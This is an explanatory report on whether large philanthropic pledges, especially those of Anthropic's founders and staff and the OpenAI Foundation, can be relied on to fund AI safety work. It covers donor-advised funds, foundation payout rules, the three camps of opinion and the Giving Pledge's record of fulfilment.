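# How reliable large philanthropic pledges are as a funding base for AI safety

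## Who pays for AI safety work, and what a pledge is

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The companies that build the leading models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, do part of this work. Nonprofits and university groups do much of the rest. They test models for dangerous abilities, study how a model might deceive its operators, advise governments and train newcomers. These groups have little or nothing to sell and depend mainly on gifts from a few very rich people.

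Far larger gifts may be on the way. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. So far, most of this wealth has only been pledged. A pledge is a statement that a donor will give money or shares later, and it may or may not be legally binding. A research group that wants to hire someone needs to know how much of the pledged wealth will turn into money, when, and on what conditions.

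### What the work costs

The main costs are people and computing time. At the small end, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, worth $9.15 million in all, or about $7,000 each. That count comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field. Established groups cost far more. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the field's largest funder listed these recent awards:

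- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab
- $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving

Coefficient Giving contributes to this growth by encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and competitive salaries. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and a group that triples its capacity on a three-year grant has a much larger payroll to cover when the grant ends.

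### Who pays

Manifund, a donation platform, gives the most detailed recent estimates of AI safety funding. Many are guesses based on public information, and the 2026 figures are largely forecasts.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its stake in OpenAI |
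| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A pool of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Several donors |
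| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Various |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with a little double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, but much of that fall depends on money that other funders had only said they would give. Longview has taken down the web page with its $200 million target, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

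These shares do not match other figures well. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. A year earlier, it had estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies a field of $450–750 million, of which $168 million would be well under half. The $168 million may leave out policy grants, and there is no agreed definition of AI safety. The ranking is reliable, but the percentages are rough. Even Manifund's *Trace*, a database of past grants, uses its compilers' best guesses for funders that do not report their donations.

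There are also fewer major donors than the number of organisations suggests. Moskovitz supplies $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he also funds Lightcone Commons. New donors have been slow to appear. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarked in its July edition that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

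Coefficient Giving began with a couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, who wanted to give away the fortune Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. They started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and teamed up with the charity evaluator GiveWell to decide how to spend the money. The joint project, Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017. It took its present name in November 2025, when Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it would open its programmes to many donors. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient finds and recommends the grants. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, so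 roughly four-fifths still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) openly acknowledges this problem, describing Coefficient and Good Ventures as "currently a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". Coefficient wants other funders partly because Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient's own staff think outstanding, such as those to certain conservative policy groups. A policy group's standing also depends on who funds it, so a group working on European law does better with European funders. Coefficient admits to mistakes that a second funder could have caught. It was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. It claims that outside donors can get two to five times as much good per dollar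 as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Coefficient has an interest in that number because it is looking for donors to advise. Its admission about Good Ventures' refusals is easier to believe because it doesn't make Coefficient look good.

Coefficient Giving adds that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. A dollar from another donor can therefore let a grantee accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures, and a grantee that loses an outside donor may have to forgo Good Ventures money as well. Diversifying is also harder than it looks. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, but one is Coefficient and another, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a Coefficient grantee.

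Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other long-standing individual donor. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has no endowment and organises rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of the fund's $34 million in 2025 went to AI. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises people who give at least $1 million a year, so its total is the sum of many private decisions, which each donor can reverse the next year. Astralis pools its donors' money and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees.

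Governments and AI companies mostly pay for their own institutes and in-house teams, which Manifund does not count, but some of their money reaches outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund of over £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. The companies' joint AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with just over $10 million, appears to be winding down. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that government institutes have struggled to keep staff and that groups like Redwood would not exist without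 philanthropy.

### From a promise to a salary

Suppose an engineer at a newly listed AI company owns shares worth $10 million and announces that half will go to AI safety. She has given nothing yet. She can still spend the money on a house, or decide in two years that she cares more about malaria, and nobody can stop her. The share price could also halve before she donates, which would reduce the pledge from $5 million to $2.5 million.

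A public pledge has little legal force. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett began in 2010, is a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Giving What We Can asks its members to give at least 10% of their income, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that this pledge is not legally binding either. Announced funding sometimes fails to arrive. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund concludes that this "seems to have not materialized", and the statement is no longer on the fund's website.

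A public pledge can at least be precise enough to check. In 2020, Tallinn made a five-year pledge tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants.

Now suppose the engineer signs a letter promising $1 million to a named research group. The group expects the money, and in some circumstances a court would make her or her estate pay, which would make the pledge binding. She may still not have to pay if the letter sets a condition that isn't met. For example, Tallinn's $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, depended on other funders putting up $10 million of their own. The engineer may also go bankrupt, or pay years late while the group hesitates to sue someone it hopes will give again.

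### Where the shares go

The next step is to transfer the shares, which the engineer cannot undo. She may first have to wait for a lockup to end. A lockup is the period after a listing when insiders may not sell their shares and often may not give them away. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027. After the transfer, the engineer usually keeps a say over which charities benefit and when, so an AI safety group may still receive nothing.

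Many employees will use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The charity becomes the legal owner of the shares and normally sells them. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends grants, which the charity nearly always approves. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so it can stay in the account for decades. Adam Nash, who sells such accounts as head of the provider Daffy, told Pollard that he expects the younger generation in AI to give more quickly than that.

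A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds and runs. In the United States it must pay out about 5% of its investment assets a year or face a penalty tax. A foundation with $1 billion must therefore pay out about $50 million a year, and it won't shrink as long as its investments grow by more than 5% a year. Reasonable running costs and, in general, gifts to donor-advised funds count towards the 5%, so a foundation can meet the rule while working charities receive much less. Some donors give well above the minimum. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", the pace at which a fortune runs out within a chosen time.

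A company can also set up a second company to hold shares and spend the proceeds on public purposes, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its Public Benefit Fund. The 5% rule applies to private foundations, not ordinary companies. How much such a fund spends, and how soon, depends on its charter, its directors and whoever can replace them.

### Grant agreements and cash

Before a fund can give money away, someone has to find a recipient and agree on terms. Coefficient has a limited number of people who can do this. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from spring 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this, because that fund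 hires part-timers for a month or two who place millions with groups that could plainly use more. The reply was that Coefficient wants to design new organisations and recruit their founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, though some good groups do go short because their renewals are waiting in a queue.

Funders can change their minds at this stage as well. Good Ventures may decline what Coefficient's staff propose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its recommendations for the year on 30 September 2026 and withdrew one three days later because it objected to the recipient's public statements. According to Manifund, the recipient had already received an earlier, faster grant, and the funders would not pay the remainder. Delay is more common than refusal. Schmidt Sciences, for example, had promised decisions on two calls for proposals by summer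 2026 but had announced no winners by November.

A signed grant agreement is the firmest promise most charities get, but it seldom brings all the cash at once. Epoch AI's *Support us* records $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, a third of the $68 million renewal, which suggests yearly instalments. The OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes by late September and paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. Its goal of $1 billion in a year refers to approved agreements, not cash. Charities need cash to pay salaries, and in rare cases even cash they have received is not final. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy estate demanded that charities return gifts, which is known as a clawback.

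### What "reliable" covers

A pledge can fail in three largely unrelated ways. The money may never come, as seems to have happened with the Navigation Fund's $20 million a year. Berger, whose organisation expects to advise many of the new donors, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what Anthropic's staff would bring.

Pledged money may also arrive late or be less than the recipient planned for. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The amount is uncertain because so much of it is in shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case a crash would shrink their gifts along with those of newer donors.

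A pledge paid in full and on time can still come with terms that take away the recipient's freedom to say what it finds. This matters most for evaluators, which are organisations outside the AI companies that test the companies' models or review their safety claims. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so an Anthropic founder's pledge would not fund it even if paid in full.

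## Three views on how far the pledges can be trusted

Opinion on the pledges falls roughly into three camps. Sceptics would discount the money heavily, because rich people who promise to give often change their minds or delay. Optimists expect most of it to arrive, because they think the people who got rich at Anthropic differ from earlier tech donors. Critics of dependence worry less about whether the donors pay than about research groups relying on gifts from the staff of companies those groups judge.

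Some people hold more than one of these views. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, expects Anthropic's staff to honour most of their pledges but also sees a danger in their paying for scrutiny of their own company.

### Why sceptics discount the pledges

A donor can make a pledge sincerely and still break it later. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money will do the most good. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, told Transformer that its members had worried for years about "value drift", a gradual change in what a person cares about, and that even leading figures had drifted. Someone who planned at 25 to live modestly may feel differently at 35, once they have children and rich friends.

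A donor may also come to believe that giving the money away would do less good than keeping it. Jeff Bezos once promised to give away most of his fortune, but Semafor reported a later interview in which he argued that his companies would do much more for society than his charitable giving. Elon Musk quickly agreed. *The Billionaire Backlash Against a Philanthropic Dream* (Schleifer, 2026) described how the Giving Pledge had gone out of fashion among the very rich. An Anthropic founder could sincerely follow Bezos's reasoning. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused AI company, so a founder might decide that keeping the shares and their influence does more for safety than any grant.

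Four researchers at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, argue that pledges can fall short even if no donor changes their mind (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025, *The Giving Pledge at 15*). They accept that some signers fully intend to give, but find that their fortunes grow faster than they give them away. A donor with $10 billion in shares that rise 15% a year gains $1.5 billion in the first year, so she could give away $1 billion, more than most foundations do, and still end the year richer. Among the living American signers from 2010, the researchers count only one couple who have already given away half their wealth.

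Signers may give by will, so a living billionaire who has grown richer hasn't broken the pledge, and a larger fortune could mean a larger gift in the end. This is a fair defence of the donor, but an AI safety group can't pay salaries now with money from a will that takes effect in 2060.

The people who run the Giving Pledge have said openly that they do not track who has given what, so a signer who gives nothing risks little beyond bad press. Collins nonetheless told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), that these failings were no reason to shut the pledge down.

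Even after donors give away their shares, charities can wait years for the money. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made this case to Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the record of a public conversation in July 2026. Reich said that wealth advisers were urging Anthropic's staff to put shares into donor-advised funds and wait to make grants until they had a strategy. The institution that holds the account earns fees on the balance, so it has little reason to hurry them. Berger answered that these funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports something like that, but pointed out that it publishes no figures for individual accounts. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years, while others leave the money there for life.

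The historian Benjamin Soskis, of the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The Mulago Foundation, which funds work on poverty, is also cautious. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) wrote for the foundation that, given the Giving Pledge's record, "we wouldn't bet the farm" on forecasts of AI giving, though plenty of new money would come.

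The weakness in the sceptics' case is that it relies mostly on billionaires who made their money first and thought about charity later, and the Anthropic donors may not behave like them. Soskis himself expects a sense of "extreme peril" and of great promise to make AI donors act more urgently than earlier ones did. Collins and colleagues would object to much of this giving even if it came on time, because they think large family foundations give a few people too much power. That objection is closer to those of the critics of dependence.

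### Why optimists expect most of the money

Anthropic's leaders talked about charity well before they had money to give. According to Pollard, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good. In 2019, before Anthropic existed, co-founder Ben Mann published a blog post on why he identified as an effective altruist. Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Any drift in their values would be visible to friends and colleagues who have made similar promises.

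Amodei also wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Fortune (2026), that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the inequality AI may bring, and he called the attitude that philanthropy is inevitably useless "cynical and nihilistic". He would find it embarrassing to adopt Bezos's position a few years later, which is a weak sanction but as strong as any the Giving Pledge has had.

Wenar's trust in these donors is notable because he has written scathing critiques of effective altruism. He told Transformer that they seem "very smart and morally motivated". David Callahan, the founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects them to give because they will have more money than they can use. "Leave your kid $14b?" he asked. Many billionaires instead keep their money invested and decide later. Callahan acknowledges that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all early on because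 they are busy, but he expects the Anthropic founders to follow through "eventually".

Optimists have two reasons to think it will be sooner. One is a shift that Callahan sees in what people expect of tech founders. Dustin Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg, with their wives, set up their giving organisations around the time Facebook went public, while they were still building companies. The precedent is mixed, though, because Collins and colleagues use Zuckerberg as their most extreme case of a fortune growing faster than its owner gives it away.

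The better reason is that many of these donors think the next few years matter more than later ones. Reich, a severe critic of donor-advised funds, notes that people at AI companies say a world of abundance may be ten or twenty years away. If they believe that, he argues, they should expect fewer problems to need charity by then than need it now, when catastrophic risks still lie ahead. Saving the money for 2050 would make little sense. Adam Nash of Daffy, who has a commercial interest in selling these donors accounts, told Pollard that people in AI "are giving now".

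Some donors have already given away shares and cannot take them back if they change their minds. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. Anthropic also rewards employees who donate their shares by adding shares of its own.

### Ransohoff's estimate and Kaufman's advice

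Most people in this debate argue about a figure from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) added up three pools of money using May 2026 company valuations.

| Pool | How she got the figure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their stake, taken as 13% of a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
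| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, made when the company was worth $350 billion, raised for growth | about $60 billion |

The total is about $370 billion. Ransohoff then assumed the donors would want to spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion. She chose 10% because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. If both companies doubled in value and the donors aimed for 15%, the figure would be roughly $100 billion a year. All charitable giving in the United States is around $600 billion a year.

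Ransohoff's $60 billion estimate for employees is conservative, since scaling up the older estimate in line with Anthropic's value would give $51–103 billion. Her 10% annual rate is much less certain. Reich notes that in earlier waves of wealth the rich gave away about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield only $4–6 billion a year. Reich's rate seems to be a share of all the donors' wealth, while Ransohoff's is a share of money already meant for charity. Even so, most of the disagreement about the headline figure comes from the assumed rate.

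Ransohoff calls her result *intended* spending and says that actual spending could be much lower. She takes the donors' intentions as given, without trying to show that they will keep their word, and asks whether enough good organisations exist to use the money. Nearly 60% of her total comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which already owns its stake, rather than from personal pledges. Without the foundation, her method gives about $15 billion a year from Anthropic's founders and staff for all causes, including AI safety.

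Other people who use the number tend to leave out those limits. One post in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series of proposals for spending the money, cites the $37–100 billion range in its case for vaccination. Berger thinks Ransohoff's inputs are reasonable as orders of magnitude, but says the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single estimate suggests.

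Donors who intend to give also need good ways to use their money. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step". In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, Allardice and Goldberg (2026) describe the system these donors are entering as broken. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. It is preparing for the new money anyway, and this year it raised investment for a supply chain of cheap mobile phones, because recipients need a phone to get the transfers.

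Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity group SecureBio Detection, argued in December 2025 that if a charity will receive a great deal of the expected money next year, an ordinary donor's dollar is worth more to it now. For example, if a charity will raise $2 million this year and $20 million next year, a $200,000 gift adds 10% to its budget this year but only 1% next year. An early gift can also pay for the managers and systems that let the charity use the larger sums well.

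The argument requires only a good chance that the money comes. Coefficient Giving is acting on similar reasoning. It raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, and Berger says that donors with cash should spend faster to bridge the gap. But following the advice is risky for the charities, which will have a bigger payroll to meet if the later money doesn't come.

Relying on these pledges may seem to repeat the mistake of relying on FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder, was a leading donor to effective altruist causes before a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Kaufman argues that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw back their past gifts even if the whole AI industry crashed. A crash would still shrink any gifts they had yet to make.

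### Why some worry even if the donors pay

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that leading AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and it requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, later wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Some evaluators, including METR, refuse such donations.

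Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He expects competition to wear down even well-meaning people unless some outside mechanism holds the whole industry accountable. But he is also "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff giving money to improve their own industry, because he thinks it is the subject they know best. The two views are compatible if the donors fund research and someone else funds the auditors, although in AI safety the same organisation often does both research and auditing.

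Donors can influence the field without pressuring anyone. On the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, one commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion thread there, raised the related problem that the new donors will probably hold similar opinions, including a good opinion of Anthropic. Even if a thousand employees each gave to the group they honestly thought best, the groups that want Anthropic to stop would still receive very little. Over several years, the field's views would come to resemble those of its donors, even if nobody censored any reports.

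Transformer guessed that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, would be among the groups to miss out. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, believes this is already happening and has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". As a rejected applicant, Elmore has reason to think badly of Coefficient, which could have turned PauseAI US down only because Coefficient's staff doubt that protest works. But her suspicion has some basis, because a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, even though moving the Moskovitz stake into a nonprofit ended any personal profit from it.

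This debate is taking place largely in publications that Coefficient funds. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer and also supports Asterisk, and both disclose this. Transformer still published Elmore's accusation, so its funding has not kept it from printing criticism, but we can't tell from one example which stories a funded outlet never thinks to pursue.

Recipients may lose credibility even if their work stays honest. The same EA Forum commenter warned that opponents could easily portray groups that take this money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". A policy group that advises a government has to worry about that charge even if it is unfair.

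Berger defends large-scale giving in general against Reich, who calls it an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny. Berger sees it as an extension of ordinary giving and a way to help people whom markets and elections neglect, such as children who need a malaria vaccine but have no vote in the United States. This is a good defence of malaria grants, but a weaker one of grants to an evaluator that assesses the donor's own company, since the public depends on an honest assessment.

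Share prices are another risk. Berger points out that the expected giving depends on two potentially volatile companies. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he hopes midsize donors will play a larger role. But if a charity has fifty midsize donors who all hold Anthropic stock, it is protected if one of them loses interest but not if Anthropic's share price falls.

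### Four questions that divide the camps

Few of these people have made forecasts precise enough to score. Their arguments still imply different answers to four questions of fact.

| Question | Sceptics | Optimists | Critics of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do donors pay pledges like these? | Seldom in full, and often only at death or into a fund that sits idle | Mostly, and faster than earlier billionaires did | Full payment would make the problem bigger |
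| What can anyone enforce? | Almost nothing while the donor still holds the shares | Little, but transfers already made are safe and most donors need no forcing | A court might compel payment, but not make a recipient independent |
| How far do the sums swing? | So far that today's valuations are a poor basis for planning | A long way, but a large fall would still leave a great deal | A long way, and for many donors at once |
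| Does the source bend the work? | They have no common answer | Not much, because the donors want safety work to succeed | Yes, mainly through which groups get to grow |

Sceptics and optimists could both feel vindicated by the same payment record. If the Anthropic founders give away 80% of their equity over thirty years, Callahan will have been right that they follow through, and so will anyone who told a research group not to hire in expectation of the money. A useful test has to measure how much reaches working charities within, say, five or ten years.

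The optimists' answer on share prices is also less reassuring than it sounds. If Anthropic's shares fell 80% from their listing price, the founders' pledge would drop from $112 billion to about $22 billion, still around twelve times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026. But at Ransohoff's rate of 10% a year, that would supply only $2.2 billion annually, which the founders would divide among all their causes.

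## How often large pledges have been paid

The Giving Pledge is the longest public record of very rich people promising to give. Its first signers have had sixteen years to pay, some of them have died, and many give through foundations whose tax returns anyone can read. The first signers have given a great deal, but most of those still alive have given well under half their wealth. Of the American signers who have died, a little over a third kept the promise.

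These findings come from a count that Collins and colleagues published in July 2025. The Giving Pledge keeps no tally, so the researchers compiled one from tax returns, lists of large gifts, press reports and donors' announcements. They took each signer's wealth from Forbes, treated a couple as one signer, and counted gifts rather than promises wherever they could. They scored each signer by dividing the money given so far by the sum of that money and the signer's remaining wealth. Laura and John Arnold, for example, had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so their score is 4.76 out of 7.69, or 62%.

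### Who the count covers

By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, 194 of them American. The researchers focused on the Americans who signed in 2010 and those who had since died.

| Group | Signers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who signed in 2010 | 57 | 43 still living, 14 dead |
| Living 2010 signers who are still billionaires | 32 | One couple past halfway; 17.8% given on average |
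| Living 2010 signers who are no longer billionaires | 11 | Seven mainly through giving, four mainly through losses or leaving their companies |
| Dead American signers from any year | 22 | Eight kept the pledge and 13 fell short; 43% given on average |

The last row adds up to only 21 because, as Nonprofit Quarterly explains, one signer lost the fortune before dying.

The combined wealth of the 32 remaining billionaires had grown 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. Their 17.8% seems to be a share of that combined wealth, so the biggest donors dominate it. Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates had given about $58 billion and Warren Buffett about $55 billion, together more than half of the $206 billion given by all the 2010 signers. Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, had given about $1 billion and still had $162 billion, for a score of 0.6%.

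Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, reported these results under a headline saying that only nine of the 256 signers had followed through. The nine are the Arnolds, who are among the 32 living billionaires, and eight of the 22 signers who have died. They make up 17% of the 54 signers in those two groups. The results leave out the other 202 signers, including everyone from outside the United States and 129 living Americans who signed after 2010.

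Some of those 202 may well have kept the pledge. David and Barbara Green, once worth $13.7 billion, gave away ownership of their shop chain, Hobby Lobby, in 2022. They are no longer billionaires, so they aren't among the 32. If all seven families whose giving took them below a billion dollars have given at least half their wealth, eight of the 43 living 2010 signers have kept the pledge, or 19%. The figure could be lower, since many of those families started with barely more than a billion and could have dropped below it without giving half.

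The report has other flaws. It puts the wealth of the 14 signers from 2010 who have died at $59 billion, but the wealth of all 22 dead signers, including those 14, at only $43.4 billion. It also leaves out Sam Bankman-Fried, whose failure is the one AI safety groups remember best, because the Giving Pledge removed him from its website after his arrest.

### Why fast growth defeats generous giving

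Suppose a woman owns $10 billion in shares that rise 15% a year, and at the end of each year she gives away 5% of what she has. In the first year her fortune reaches $11.5 billion and she gives $575 million. She has $10.925 billion left, so her fortune grows 9.25% a year even after her gifts. After 15 years she has given about $17 billion and still holds about $38 billion, so she has given away only 31% of the combined total.

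The living signers' fortunes grew at almost exactly this pace. A rise of 283% over 15 years is about 9.4% a year, compounded. (Collins and colleagues say almost 19% a year, but they divided the total rise by 15.)

| Growth per year | Given per year | Total given after 15 years | Still held | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | $17.2 billion | $37.7 billion | 31% |
| 15% | 8.5% | $21.5 billion | $21.5 billion | 50% |
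| None | 5% | $5.4 billion | $4.6 billion | 54% |

Charities get three times as much from the donor in the top row, who breaks the Giving Pledge, as from the donor in the bottom row, who keeps it. The real signers also look better when their giving is measured in dollars. The 32 were worth roughly $237 billion in 2010, half of which is about $119 billion. Their score of 17.8% implies gifts of nearly $200 billion. Some of that came before they signed, but they may already have given half of what they had when they made the promise.

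A falling fortune makes it easier to keep a pledge to give a percentage of one's wealth. T. Boone Pickens, a Texas oilman, was worth $4 billion in 2007, lost heavily in the financial crisis, and died in 2019 with $500 million. He had given about $1 billion, or 67% of his gifts and remaining fortune combined, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists him among the eight who kept the pledge. If AI shares crashed, their owners would find it easier to give the promised percentage, but charities would get less.

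The scoring also values each gift on the day the donor made it, but values the remaining shares at today's price. In 2006 Buffett earmarked Berkshire Hathaway shares worth 83% of his fortune and began giving the Gates Foundation 5% of the remaining balance each year. On that schedule, he would have given away about 60% of the earmarked shares by 2024, or about half of his 2006 fortune. His score is only about 25% because the shares he kept have risen so much.

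Donors can avoid this problem by handing over shares early. If the woman with $10 billion gave away half her shares on the first day, she would fulfil her pledge immediately, and the charity's half would grow to about $41 billion in 15 years if it made no grants. For example, the venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne put $34 million into their foundation between 2001 and 2016, largely in fast-growing shares such as Amazon's and Google's. The foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants and still has $227 million.

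Collins told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the widening gap was "not the fault of the billionaires" but a result of how the economy works. Growth in wealth can't be the whole explanation, because people with shares in the same company have given very different amounts. MacKenzie Scott received her Amazon shares when she divorced Jeff Bezos in 2019. *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026) cites Forbes estimates from 2025 that Scott had given away about 40% of her wealth and Bezos about 1.7%.

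### Whether a living signer has broken the promise

A low score doesn't mean a living signer has defaulted, because the pledge also allows payment by will. The Giving Pledge's *Frequently asked questions* present this as deliberate, and in *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), Buffett promises more than 99% of his wealth "during my lifetime or at death".

Pledgers who have died are therefore the better test, though even their totals can still change. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 with about $20 billion, having given $2 billion during his life. Nonprofit Quarterly puts the share of his wealth that went to charity at 18%. His estate then made a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026), which would bring the share to about a third. The Giving Pledge's website names him as an example of someone who fulfils the pledge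 through his estate. His estate may still do so, but charities have already waited eight years.

The promise also doesn't say what counts as a donor's wealth. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation safety, signed a month before he died in 2012. By then he had moved about half his assets into trusts for his heirs. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that he gave about 16% of his fortune but was in "technical compliance", because much of it no longer legally belonged to him. His will would have left nothing to charity if there had been no US estate tax when he died.

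Lutz quotes a reply from the Giving Pledge, which said that Collins and colleagues had relied on incomplete data and had excluded gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The data are incomplete, because donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors, companies that billionaires set up for their giving publish only what they choose, and some people give anonymously. Elaine and Ken Langone, for example, have publicly given $371 million, but outsiders don't know what else they have given. The Giving Pledge is wrong about the exclusion, because gifts to foundations make up $164 billion of the $206 billion total.

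The Giving Pledge's interim head, Taryn Jensen, has said that many signers have already met their commitments. Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge*, reports her statement but gives no number to support it. Melinda French Gates, one of the pledge's founders, said no when asked whether her fellow billionaires had given enough, according to Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*.

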